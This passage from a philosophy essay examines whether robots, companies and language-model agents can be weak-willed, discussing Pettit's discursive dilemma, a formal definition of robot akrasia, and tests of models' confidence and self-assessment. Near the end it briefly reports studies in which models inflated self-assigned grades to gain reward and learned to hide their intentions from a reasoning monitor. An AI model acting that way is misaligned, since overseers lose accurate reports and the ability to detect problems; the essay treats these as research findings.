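The interpreter can test whether the robot could have resisted by raising the stakes. Levy notes that Nessa would have worked on her paper if someone had paid her to, which suggests that the television did not compel her. Suppose that the robot makes 20 trips with a low battery, the station in view and an urgent parcel worth 20. By its own reckoning, taking B now loses it 5 units instead of 1. If something sent it down B half the time regardless of the stakes, it would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking B on two or fewer of the 20 trips. Taking B that rarely would therefore be strong evidence that the robot can resist the pull.

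It would still leave open whether the robot could have resisted with an ordinary parcel. To find out, the interpreter should look for something the robot could have done at the time, as Mele does with Ian. Perhaps the robot can turn its camera away from the station, and takes A whenever it does. If it could just as easily have turned the camera away on the trips when it took B, it had a way to resist and did not use it. The six trips on which it saw the station and took A are weaker evidence, because conditions may have been different.

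To meet the last condition, the robot should guard against another such trip instead of raising its estimate of B. An apology that its engineers programmed it to print after every late delivery would not count, because the robot would print the same apology if a puncture had delayed it.

### A planner and a charger-seeking routine

Suppose an engineer tells the interpreter how the robot works. A planner compares the routes and selects A. A separate routine scans for the charging station and, when the battery is low, sometimes overrides the planner and steers the robot towards it. This description doesn't give the interpreter enough information to decide whether the robot is akratic, although it sounds like akrasia.

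In one version, the routine takes over the wheels whenever a circuit closes, and the planner can't prevent it. The planner's judgement persists, and the routine may serve a real desire to charge, but the robot can't resist, so the closest human equivalent is compulsion. If the engineers intended the routine to work like this, the robot is not malfunctioning, and the unnecessary trips on B are a design limitation.

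In another version, the planner and the routine compete for control, much as Haas describes, and the robot can influence the result by turning its camera away or spending computing time on suppressing the routine. It does so reliably when a parcel is urgent. With an ordinary parcel, it sometimes lets the routine take control while still rating A as better. Afterwards it records the trip as a lapse and looks for ways to avoid the next one. This robot meets all four conditions, even if every part of it works as the engineers intended.

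But it meets them only if the planner's verdict is the robot's own judgement rather than the output of one component. The verdict should also guide the robot's advice, its promises about delivery times and its plans for later trips. If the planner only sends a signal to the wheels, the robot has not gone against any judgement of its own.

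## Judging groups and artificial systems, whose parts can be inspected

The mail robot is akratic only if its planner's verdict is the robot's own judgement, and we cannot settle that by reading the program. The same question arises for committees and companies, where it is easier to study because their parts are people who vote, keep minutes and can explain what they meant.

### A conclusion that every member rejects

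In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, Pettit imagines a company owned by its three employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Question | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2 to 1 |
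| Would the protection work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, 2 to 1 |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 2 to 1 |
| Should we give up the rise? | No | No | No | No, 3 to 0 |

Every employee is consistent, since each rejects one premise and therefore the conclusion. But the employees accept each premise by two votes to one, and together the premises support giving up the rise. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow its members' opinions on every question, or it can ensure that its own opinions are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

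Three people can answer three yes-or-no questions in 512 ways. In 64 of these, each question gets a majority of yes answers, and in 42 of the 64, most members reject the conclusion that those majorities support. In six of those 42, including this one, all three members reject it. Real opinions are not spread evenly over the possibilities, but the conflict does not require an unusual set of voters.

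The employees could vote only on the final question and keep the rise, but the company's opinions would then contradict each other. They could let their votes on the premises settle the question, and the company would give up the rise although nobody voted for that. Or they could keep the rise and overturn one of the premises.

Pettit expects groups with a purpose to let the premises decide most of the time, because the same problem builds up over the years. A political party promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to spend more on everything else. If it takes a majority vote each time, it can end up committed to all three, even if every member has a consistent view of the budget. The party would then become a laughing-stock, as it would if it kept dropping old promises to make room for new ones.

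Opinion polls may find that the public wants the same three things. Pettit thinks we should not criticise the public for this, because it never undertook to make its opinions consistent. Calling the public weak-willed would be a mistaken ascription, because it would attribute the views of several different majorities to a single mind.

### When a group acts against its judgement

Suppose the company's rules let the premises decide, and the chair announces that the company will give up the rise. Pettit notes that no employee intends this at that moment. The company can act only through its employees, so they have to form the intention afterwards, and they may not. If they pay themselves the rise while the decision still stands, the company has acted against its own judgement, though each employee has done what he or she thought best. Hernandez Flowerman (2024) reports in *Weakness of Political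 Will* that List and Pettit trace group akrasia to this source: individuals "face conflicts between acting for the group and acting for themselves".

An interpreter can read the minutes to help decide whether the company was akratic, since the payment alone does not establish this. If the rules let the vote on the final question decide, the company never judged that it should give up the rise, and anyone who inferred such a judgement from the premises was mistaken. If the payroll software failed to carry out an instruction to cancel the rise, there was a malfunction. If the employees met again and decided that the danger was not serious after all, the company changed its mind. The company was akratic if the decision to give up the rise was still in force, the employees knew this and could have carried it out, and they paid themselves anyway.

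Pettit describes akrasia as a failure of unity, following Plato's comparison between the constitution of a city and that of a soul. When the employees announce "we will give up the rise", they present the company as a single agent that will do what it says. If they then fail to act together, the company has failed to be that agent. Pettit calls this a constitutional disorder and thinks that individual akrasia is similar, since a person who declares what she will do also vouches for desires that may not lead her to do it.

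The word "disorder" seems to conflict with his own condition that nothing in an akratic agent is abnormal. The company example suggests a way to reconcile the two. Every employee is working normally and the procedure has produced a decision as it should, but the group has not brought its members' conduct into line with that decision. An engineer who inspected the parts one at a time would find no fault in any of them.

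Inspecting the members can also mislead. Lars Moen points out that people can make a group form judgements they know to be false by misreporting what they believe. C, who cannot bear the loss of pay, could vote that the protection would not work. That premise would then lose by two votes to one, and the company would keep the pay rise. An interpreter who interviewed the employees in private would find that most of them think the protection would work, and might conclude that the company was ignoring what it knew, when in fact it was acting on its official judgement. That judgement would be false because of C's motives, not because of a weakness in the company.

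Hernandez Flowerman objects that List and Pettit have found only one way for a group's will to fail. A government can also fail to commit itself to its own basic aims, misjudge which options it has, fail to act on a decision, or act on it and not follow through. The main example is the United States' failure to deal with climate change, which Hernandez Flowerman attributes partly to polarisation. Two parties, each with its own reasons, support incompatible proposals, and the government does nothing.

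This list suggests useful places to look, but most of the cases on it are not akrasia in Davidson's sense. A legislature stuck between two proposals has not reached a verdict that it could act against, and one that misjudges its options has made a mistake. Hernandez Flowerman reserves the name "true akrasia" for a break between a group's judgement about what it ought to do and its decision to act on that judgement. Finding such a break in climate policy would require a judgement that the government as a whole had endorsed, such as a target it had written into law, and a later decision that knowingly went against it. A survey in which most citizens want more action would not show that the government had made such a judgement.

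Silver (2024) gives a harder case in *Corporate Weakness of Will*. An invented furniture company declares that diversity in hiring and promotion is among its highest priorities. Seven years later, an audit finds it less diverse than 90% of comparable firms and no more diverse than when it made the declaration. Silver thinks weakness is the natural diagnosis. Some philosophers have thought that firms are less prone to weakness than people, because firms act by established rules and presumably feel no temptation. Silver replies that an organisation with rules can still break them, and that weakness need not involve any particular feeling even in people. Austin's example of someone calmly taking a second helping of ice cream supports the last point.

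Silver admits that corporate weakness of will is hard to tell from an insincere declaration or the work of rogue employees. If the directors never meant what they published, the ascription was mistaken. The company's other conduct is the best evidence of whether they meant it. Directors who did would probably have set aside money, asked for figures each year and objected when the figures were bad. The case for akrasia is good if they did all this and then approved the usual hires because it was quicker, but poor if nobody mentioned the declaration after the press release.

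### Who turns the members into an agent

Pettit holds that group agents are "made, not born". Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks who makes them. If a group becomes an agent by starting to reason as a group, it seems the group must already be an agent to start.

Part of the puzzle is why inconsistent majorities are a problem at all. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether it should drop one of two programmes to show Olympic diving. Most want one dropped, but most want to keep the first and most want to keep the second. The viewers have no problem to solve, because they are only three people who disagree. Pettit can answer that the employees, unlike the viewers, share a purpose, and each intends that they pursue it together. These are intentions of individuals, so they explain the pressure to be consistent without assuming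 a group agent, and Townsend accepts this much of Pettit's answer.

Pettit favours a procedure in which members take a provisional vote, check the result for inconsistencies and then vote on which opinion to revise. Townsend objects that the members cannot bring the group into being by jointly setting out to reason this way. On Townsend's account, the group does the reasoning and the members serve as its machinery, and people cannot intend to be parts of another agent's thinking. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status as an agent also depends on whether outsiders recognise it as one.

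The argument would also rule out ordinary cases. A juror can intend to help a jury reach a verdict, knowing that she may have to accept one she opposes, and she still decides for herself when to raise her hand. The employees can also adopt a set of rules before the rules have produced any judgement. Besides, Townsend's puzzle is about how a group becomes an agent, while the interpreter wants to know whether the group is an agent when it acts. The suggestion about recognition does help the interpreter, because if creditors, courts and the employees hold the company to its announcements, the company has a standard that it can accept and fall short of.

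### Robots that meet a definition of akrasia

An interpreter can inspect a robot's judgement directly, or at least whatever its engineers have labelled a judgement. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) set out to define akrasia precisely enough for a machine to satisfy the definition. They wanted to prevent akratic robots, especially on the battlefield, where a single lapse could be disastrous.

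Their definition, which they take from Augustine, has eight conditions. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, present it in full. Applied to the mail robot, it counts a trip on route B as akratic if and only if:

1. The robot believes that it ought to take route A.
2. It desires to take route B.
3. Taking B rules out taking A.
4. The robot knows this.
5. As it turns onto B, its desire to take B overrides its belief that it ought to take A.
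6. It takes B.
7. It takes B as a result of that desire.
8. At some later time, it believes that it ought to have taken A instead.

The researchers expressed such conditions in a formal language with symbols for belief, knowledge, desire, intention and obligation, each tied to an agent and a time. For example, B(*a*, *t*, *φ*) means that agent *a* believes *φ* at time *t*. They demonstrated the idea with two real robots that faced a temptation to violate the principles of just war.

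One of the language's rules of inference bears directly on whether akrasia is possible. If an agent believes that it is in certain circumstances, believes that it ought to do something in those circumstances, and really ought to do it, the rule allows the conclusion that the agent knows it *intends* to do it. This is close to Hare's view that nobody sincerely accepts an "ought" without setting out to obey it. A robot that reasoned only by such rules would have trouble being akratic, so the conflict has to come from something other than these rules.

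The researchers treat a robot as a fixed base on which engineers install removable modules, each with its own store of information, so one module could supply a desire that conflicts with an obligation stored in another. But this design makes it less clear that one agent has both the desire and the obligation. If an engineer can remove the module that supplies the desire without changing the obligation, the robot may be more like the company's employees before they had any rules than like Smith at the checkout.

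A program could also meet the eight conditions without making any judgement. A programmer could store the entries "ought: A", "wants: B" and "cannot take both", add an instruction to follow the second entry whenever the charging station is in view, and have the robot store "should have taken A" when it gets back. If belief and desire are nothing more than stored entries with those names, this robot is akratic. But it is only carrying out a script, and it would drive exactly as before if the programmer renamed "ought" as "X17".

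The interpreter can test whether the entry is more than a label by deleting it. If only the printed confession changes, crediting the robot with a judgement was a mistaken ascription, and the program did what its author intended. If the robot also starts giving other robots different advice, promising later deliveries and planning its afternoon differently, the entry functioned as a judgement.

Even then, the definition omits a requirement of akrasia, which is that the robot could have resisted its desire. A robot that always acts on its desire, however urgent the parcel, would meet all eight conditions, although its behaviour is closer to compulsion. Believing that one ought to do something is also different from judging it best overall, since a robot could recognise a duty and think that other considerations outweigh it.

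Bringsjord and Giancola acknowledge that "overrides" in the fifth condition stands for a purely mechanical process. They contrast this with the surge of emotion that people usually feel when they give in, and attribute only a "purely intellectual" akrasia to robots, on the grounds that robots lack subjective awareness and cannot be persons. The ambiguity of "overrides" is a bigger problem than the missing emotion, since people can give in calmly. The word could describe either a planner losing a fair contest or a circuit cutting the planner off.

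The researchers' proposed safeguard, which uses several layers of ethical reasoning, can also fail in a way that is easy to mistake for akrasia. A fast, shallow layer determines whether a situation needs deliberate ethical thought. Slower layers compare the situation with past cases or reason about it formally only if the fast layer flags it. If the fast layer misses a situation that matters, the robot may do something its slower layers would have rejected. This is not akrasia, because the robot never formed a judgement to act against. If the fast layer worked to specification, the failure is a design limitation.

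### Whether the machine's intentions are its own

A sceptic may say that no programmed robot takes route B intentionally, because any intention belongs to the programmer. Pettit considers a similar doubt about groups. Some philosophers hold that a system that behaves like an agent is an agent only if its behaviour comes from its own internal organisation, not from remote control or someone's advance rigging. Pettit thinks groups meet this condition because they form their judgements through their own procedures.

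Robots can fall on either side of this line. The scripted robot is rigged, because its programmer chose both the route and the lapse. But suppose engineers give a robot the general aims of delivering mail and staying charged, along with the means to plan. If it then turns down a corridor built after they wrote the program, nobody chose that turn for it. The engineers did choose its aims, but founders also choose a company's aims, and that does not make every later decision the founders' own.

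The sceptic could instead question what the robot's states mean. Some philosophers think that a state is about something definite only if natural selection or training gave it that role. Pettit replies that a group's judgements get their meaning from the words its members use. This answer is harder to apply to a robot. The employees understand the word "bearable" and apply it each time the company decides something, whereas the engineer who typed "ought" may have left the firm. That leaves the entry's role in the robot's conduct, which deleting the entry would reveal.

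A demonstration built to exhibit akrasia is therefore weak evidence of it. The evidence would be stronger if engineers gave a robot general abilities and it then began to act against its own judgments, record these lapses and look for ways to prevent them, without having been programmed to do so.

### An agent that keeps a belief it judges unjustified

Nobody writes out the steps by which a language model reaches its answers, so the worry about scripts is less pressing. Its training may still have taught it to imitate people who describe their own weakness. Agolli's question about such systems concerns belief. In the software library case, a reliable evaluator mistakenly warns the agent about its reasoning. The agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion, which is correct. Agolli asks whether the agent should give up that conclusion.

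Some philosophers think the warning removes the agent's justification for its belief, even though the warning is misleading. Others think the agent should reject the warning, or that it can rationally keep both the belief and the judgement that the belief is unjustified. Agolli finds a better argument for obeying the warning, which does not depend on settling this dispute. If an agent cannot tell good warnings from bad ones, and most are good, it will do best over many cases by always obeying them. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people are normally in this position, because they could do better only by being sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

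An AI agent might not be in this position. The process that decides whether to keep a conclusion could respond to an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that the agent's self-assessment has no access to. Agolli calls such an agent *dissociated* and works through an example with invented numbers. An agent receives 1,000 warnings, 900 right and 100 wrong. It scores a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses a point for keeping an ill-founded one, and gets nothing for giving a conclusion up.

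- If it obeys every warning, it scores 0.
- If it ignores every warning, it scores 100 − 900 = −800.
- Suppose the signal is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 good conclusions and 45 bad ones, and scores 50.

The self-assessment uses some information of its own, such as the result of an imperfect check on the reasoning. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

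| Signal | Check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps the conclusion and approves it |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps the conclusion but judges it unjustified |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up the conclusion |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up the conclusion |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it is wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. Agolli uses *veto* for a rule that would force the agent to obey the self-assessment. The veto would change only those 101 cases, and because the self-assessment is wrong in most of them, the score would fall from 50 to 37 despite the excellent overall record.

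The self-assessment is still useful for deciding which conclusions to check. Suppose that the agent also reports its conclusions, with the same points at stake, and can have any of them verified first for 0.2 points, which prevents bad reports. For the 101 disputed conclusions, reporting without checking earns 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them all earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 approved ones, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and checks only those it judges unjustified.

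The result depends heavily on the quality of the signal. If the signal were present in 11% of the ill-founded cases instead of 5%, the agent would keep 99 bad conclusions and score −4, so obeying every warning would be slightly better. The result also depends on the penalty for keeping a bad conclusion. If that penalty were three points, the agent would score −40 even with the original signal. Agolli acknowledges that the example establishes only a possibility, but that is enough to refute the assumption that removing a conflict must improve the agent.

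### Why the conflict does not identify the fault

Agolli contrasts the security case with an auditing agent that concludes that someone paid an invoice twice. Its only evidence is that two ledger entries share an identifier, but identifiers in this ledger are not unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly rejects the conclusion, but it continues to believe it. Both agents believe something they judge unjustified, but the auditor should drop its belief, whereas the security agent needs better information for its self-assessment.

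No rule based only on the conflict can distinguish these agents. Agolli imagines two groups of 1,000 warned cases. In each, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects all of them. In the first group 95 of the 140 are well-founded, and in the second 45 are. Letting the self-assessment veto the conclusions lowers the score from 50 to 0 in the first group and raises it from −50 to 0 in the second, though the pattern of conflict is the same in both.

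One could also remove the conflict by making the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, which Agolli calls the *echo*. But the auditor would then lose the original self-assessment, which was right. Agolli cites experiments in which similar measures did harm. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models prompted to review their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting (2025) found that when a model's own grades determined its rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

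Every part of the security agent may be working as its designers intended, in which case its conflict is not a malfunction. If the designers never gave the self-assessment access to the signal, the fault is a design limitation, and they can fix it by providing that access while keeping the self-assessment's own checks. The agent may still be epistemically akratic, depending on whether it really holds both the belief and the judgement against it.

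### Two prompts and one agent

A user can easily prompt a language model to assert that a function is open to attack, and then prompt it to assert that its analysis does not justify that claim. Agolli argues that this is no evidence of akrasia. The model may have believed neither statement. It may also have reported an evaluator's criticism of its work without accepting it, or reported low confidence in a belief without judging that it ought to give the belief up.

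The agent's conclusion counts as a belief only if the agent uses it as a premise in further reasoning and acts on it. The criticism counts as a judgement only if it affects how the agent reports the conclusion and whether it asks for a check. Suppose the security agent starts writing a repair for the function and searches other programs for the same flaw, but describes the flaw as unconfirmed in its report and requests a second investigation. This behaviour would be much better evidence that the agent holds both the belief and the judgement than any pair of answers.

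Agolli also proposes an experiment to show that there are two attitudes with separate grounds. The experimenter first strengthens or weakens the internal signal without changing the warning. In a dissociated agent, this should affect whether the agent keeps its conclusion, but it should not affect the agent's self-assessment. The experimenter then changes the evaluator's record without changing the signal. This should affect the self-assessment, but not whether the agent keeps its conclusion if the signal is strong.

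This would rule out a single attitude that the agent expresses inconsistently, but not two systems that happen to share a computer, because neuropsychologists use the same pattern as evidence of separate mechanisms. The more independent the two processes are, the more they resemble two employees who disagree rather than one person with conflicting attitudes. They would be one agent if both guided the same continuing work, as when the security agent writes the repair because of its belief and labels it unconfirmed because of its judgement. Agolli observes that the argument against the veto holds whether there is one agent or two, since a designer who lets one component overrule another needs to know which is better informed.

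### What models say and what they do

Of the experiments Agolli cites, the one by Wang and colleagues (2026) comes closest to akratic action. They found that models' stated confidence does not guide their decisions about whether to answer a question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer makes it best to decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining earns 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80%. If a model answers when its stated confidence is 60%, its expected score at that confidence is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.

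This is a departure from the model's ascribed beliefs and desires if we ascribe to it 60% confidence and the aim of scoring well. But mistaken ascription is the more likely verdict, because the number in the model's reply may not be the confidence it acts on. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) report causal evidence that confidence represented inside models drives their decisions to decline. If both findings hold for the same model, the number in its reply poorly reflects the internal confidence that influences its choices.

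To test for akrasia, an experimenter would have to ask the model for more than its level of confidence. She could have it state which option is better given the penalties, let it choose, and then ask it to advise another model with the same question and confidence. If the model said declining was better, answered anyway, and then advised the other model to decline, she could raise the penalty to find out whether it could hold back from answering. She should also offer points for declining, in case the model values giving an answer.

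Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer was correct. On one set of questions, a classifier for one model scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave a score of 0.74. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer but consistently give a wrong one.

A system can contain information without having made a judgement, so this result doesn't by itself show that the model knows better. A library contains the right answers to many questions that its librarian gets wrong. If the model never uses the information, an observer is mistaken to ascribe the knowledge to it, and the failure to use it is probably a design limitation. To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter could alter the internal state directly and see whether the model's advice and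 plans change. She would need to do this on several kinds of question, because the classifiers transferred poorly from one set to another.

A model that abandons an answer under pressure has most likely changed its mind, perhaps too readily, so it no longer holds a judgement that it could be acting against. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its answer, and then offered it contrary advice. The model was very sensitive to the advice when its confidence was below a certain level, and abruptly became resistant above that level. It also gave contrary advice more weight than a Bayesian calculation would. To test whether the model still holds its original judgement, the experimenter has to ask while the advice is still in the conversation. Getting the original answer in a new conversation would not show that the model had kept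 its judgement, since the advice would be gone.

All of these tests rely partly on models' self-reports, which Lindsey (2025) gives reason to treat with caution. He planted representations of known concepts in a model's internal states and asked the model about those states. The most capable models he tested succeeded on about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but only on simple tasks. Newer models may do better at both. Until someone has measured how reliable a particular model's self-reports are, an interpreter should treat its account of its own lapse as a clue to check against its conduct.

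### Tests for the dissociated agent

None of these experiments shows that a dissociated agent exists. They mostly measure whether answers are correct, while Agolli's argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. These can differ, because an agent can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, or a false one by reasoning well from misleading information.

The first of Agolli's proposed tests therefore uses investigations of both kinds, with warnings that vary independently in whether they are right, how reliable their source is and how forcefully they are put. Researchers take the warned cases that the self-assessment rejects and compare how often the signal is present when the reasoning was sound and when it was unsound. In the worked example, the signal is present in 57 of 60 sound cases and 44 of 880 unsound ones, so it is 19 times as likely in the sound cases. With the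 stakes Agolli assumes, keeping the disputed conclusions is worthwhile only if this ratio is above about 15.

Next, the researcher changes the signal and the evaluator's record to see whether each affects only what it should. She then uses a fixed set of investigations, kept out of all training, to compare ways of removing the conflict. Agolli predicts that the veto will make agents discard more sound conclusions after misleading warnings. Giving the self-assessment the missing information should reduce conflict without that loss. Rewarding agreement could help or harm, depending on which process the training changes.

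The last test is for concealment. A model that has learned to approve its own conclusions may still be able to find a mistake in them if someone asks in another way, for instance by presenting the same reasoning as a stranger's work. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning eventually learned to hide their intentions from it. If developers train a model until it no longer reports conflict, an interpreter who finds no conflict learns very little about whether one remains.
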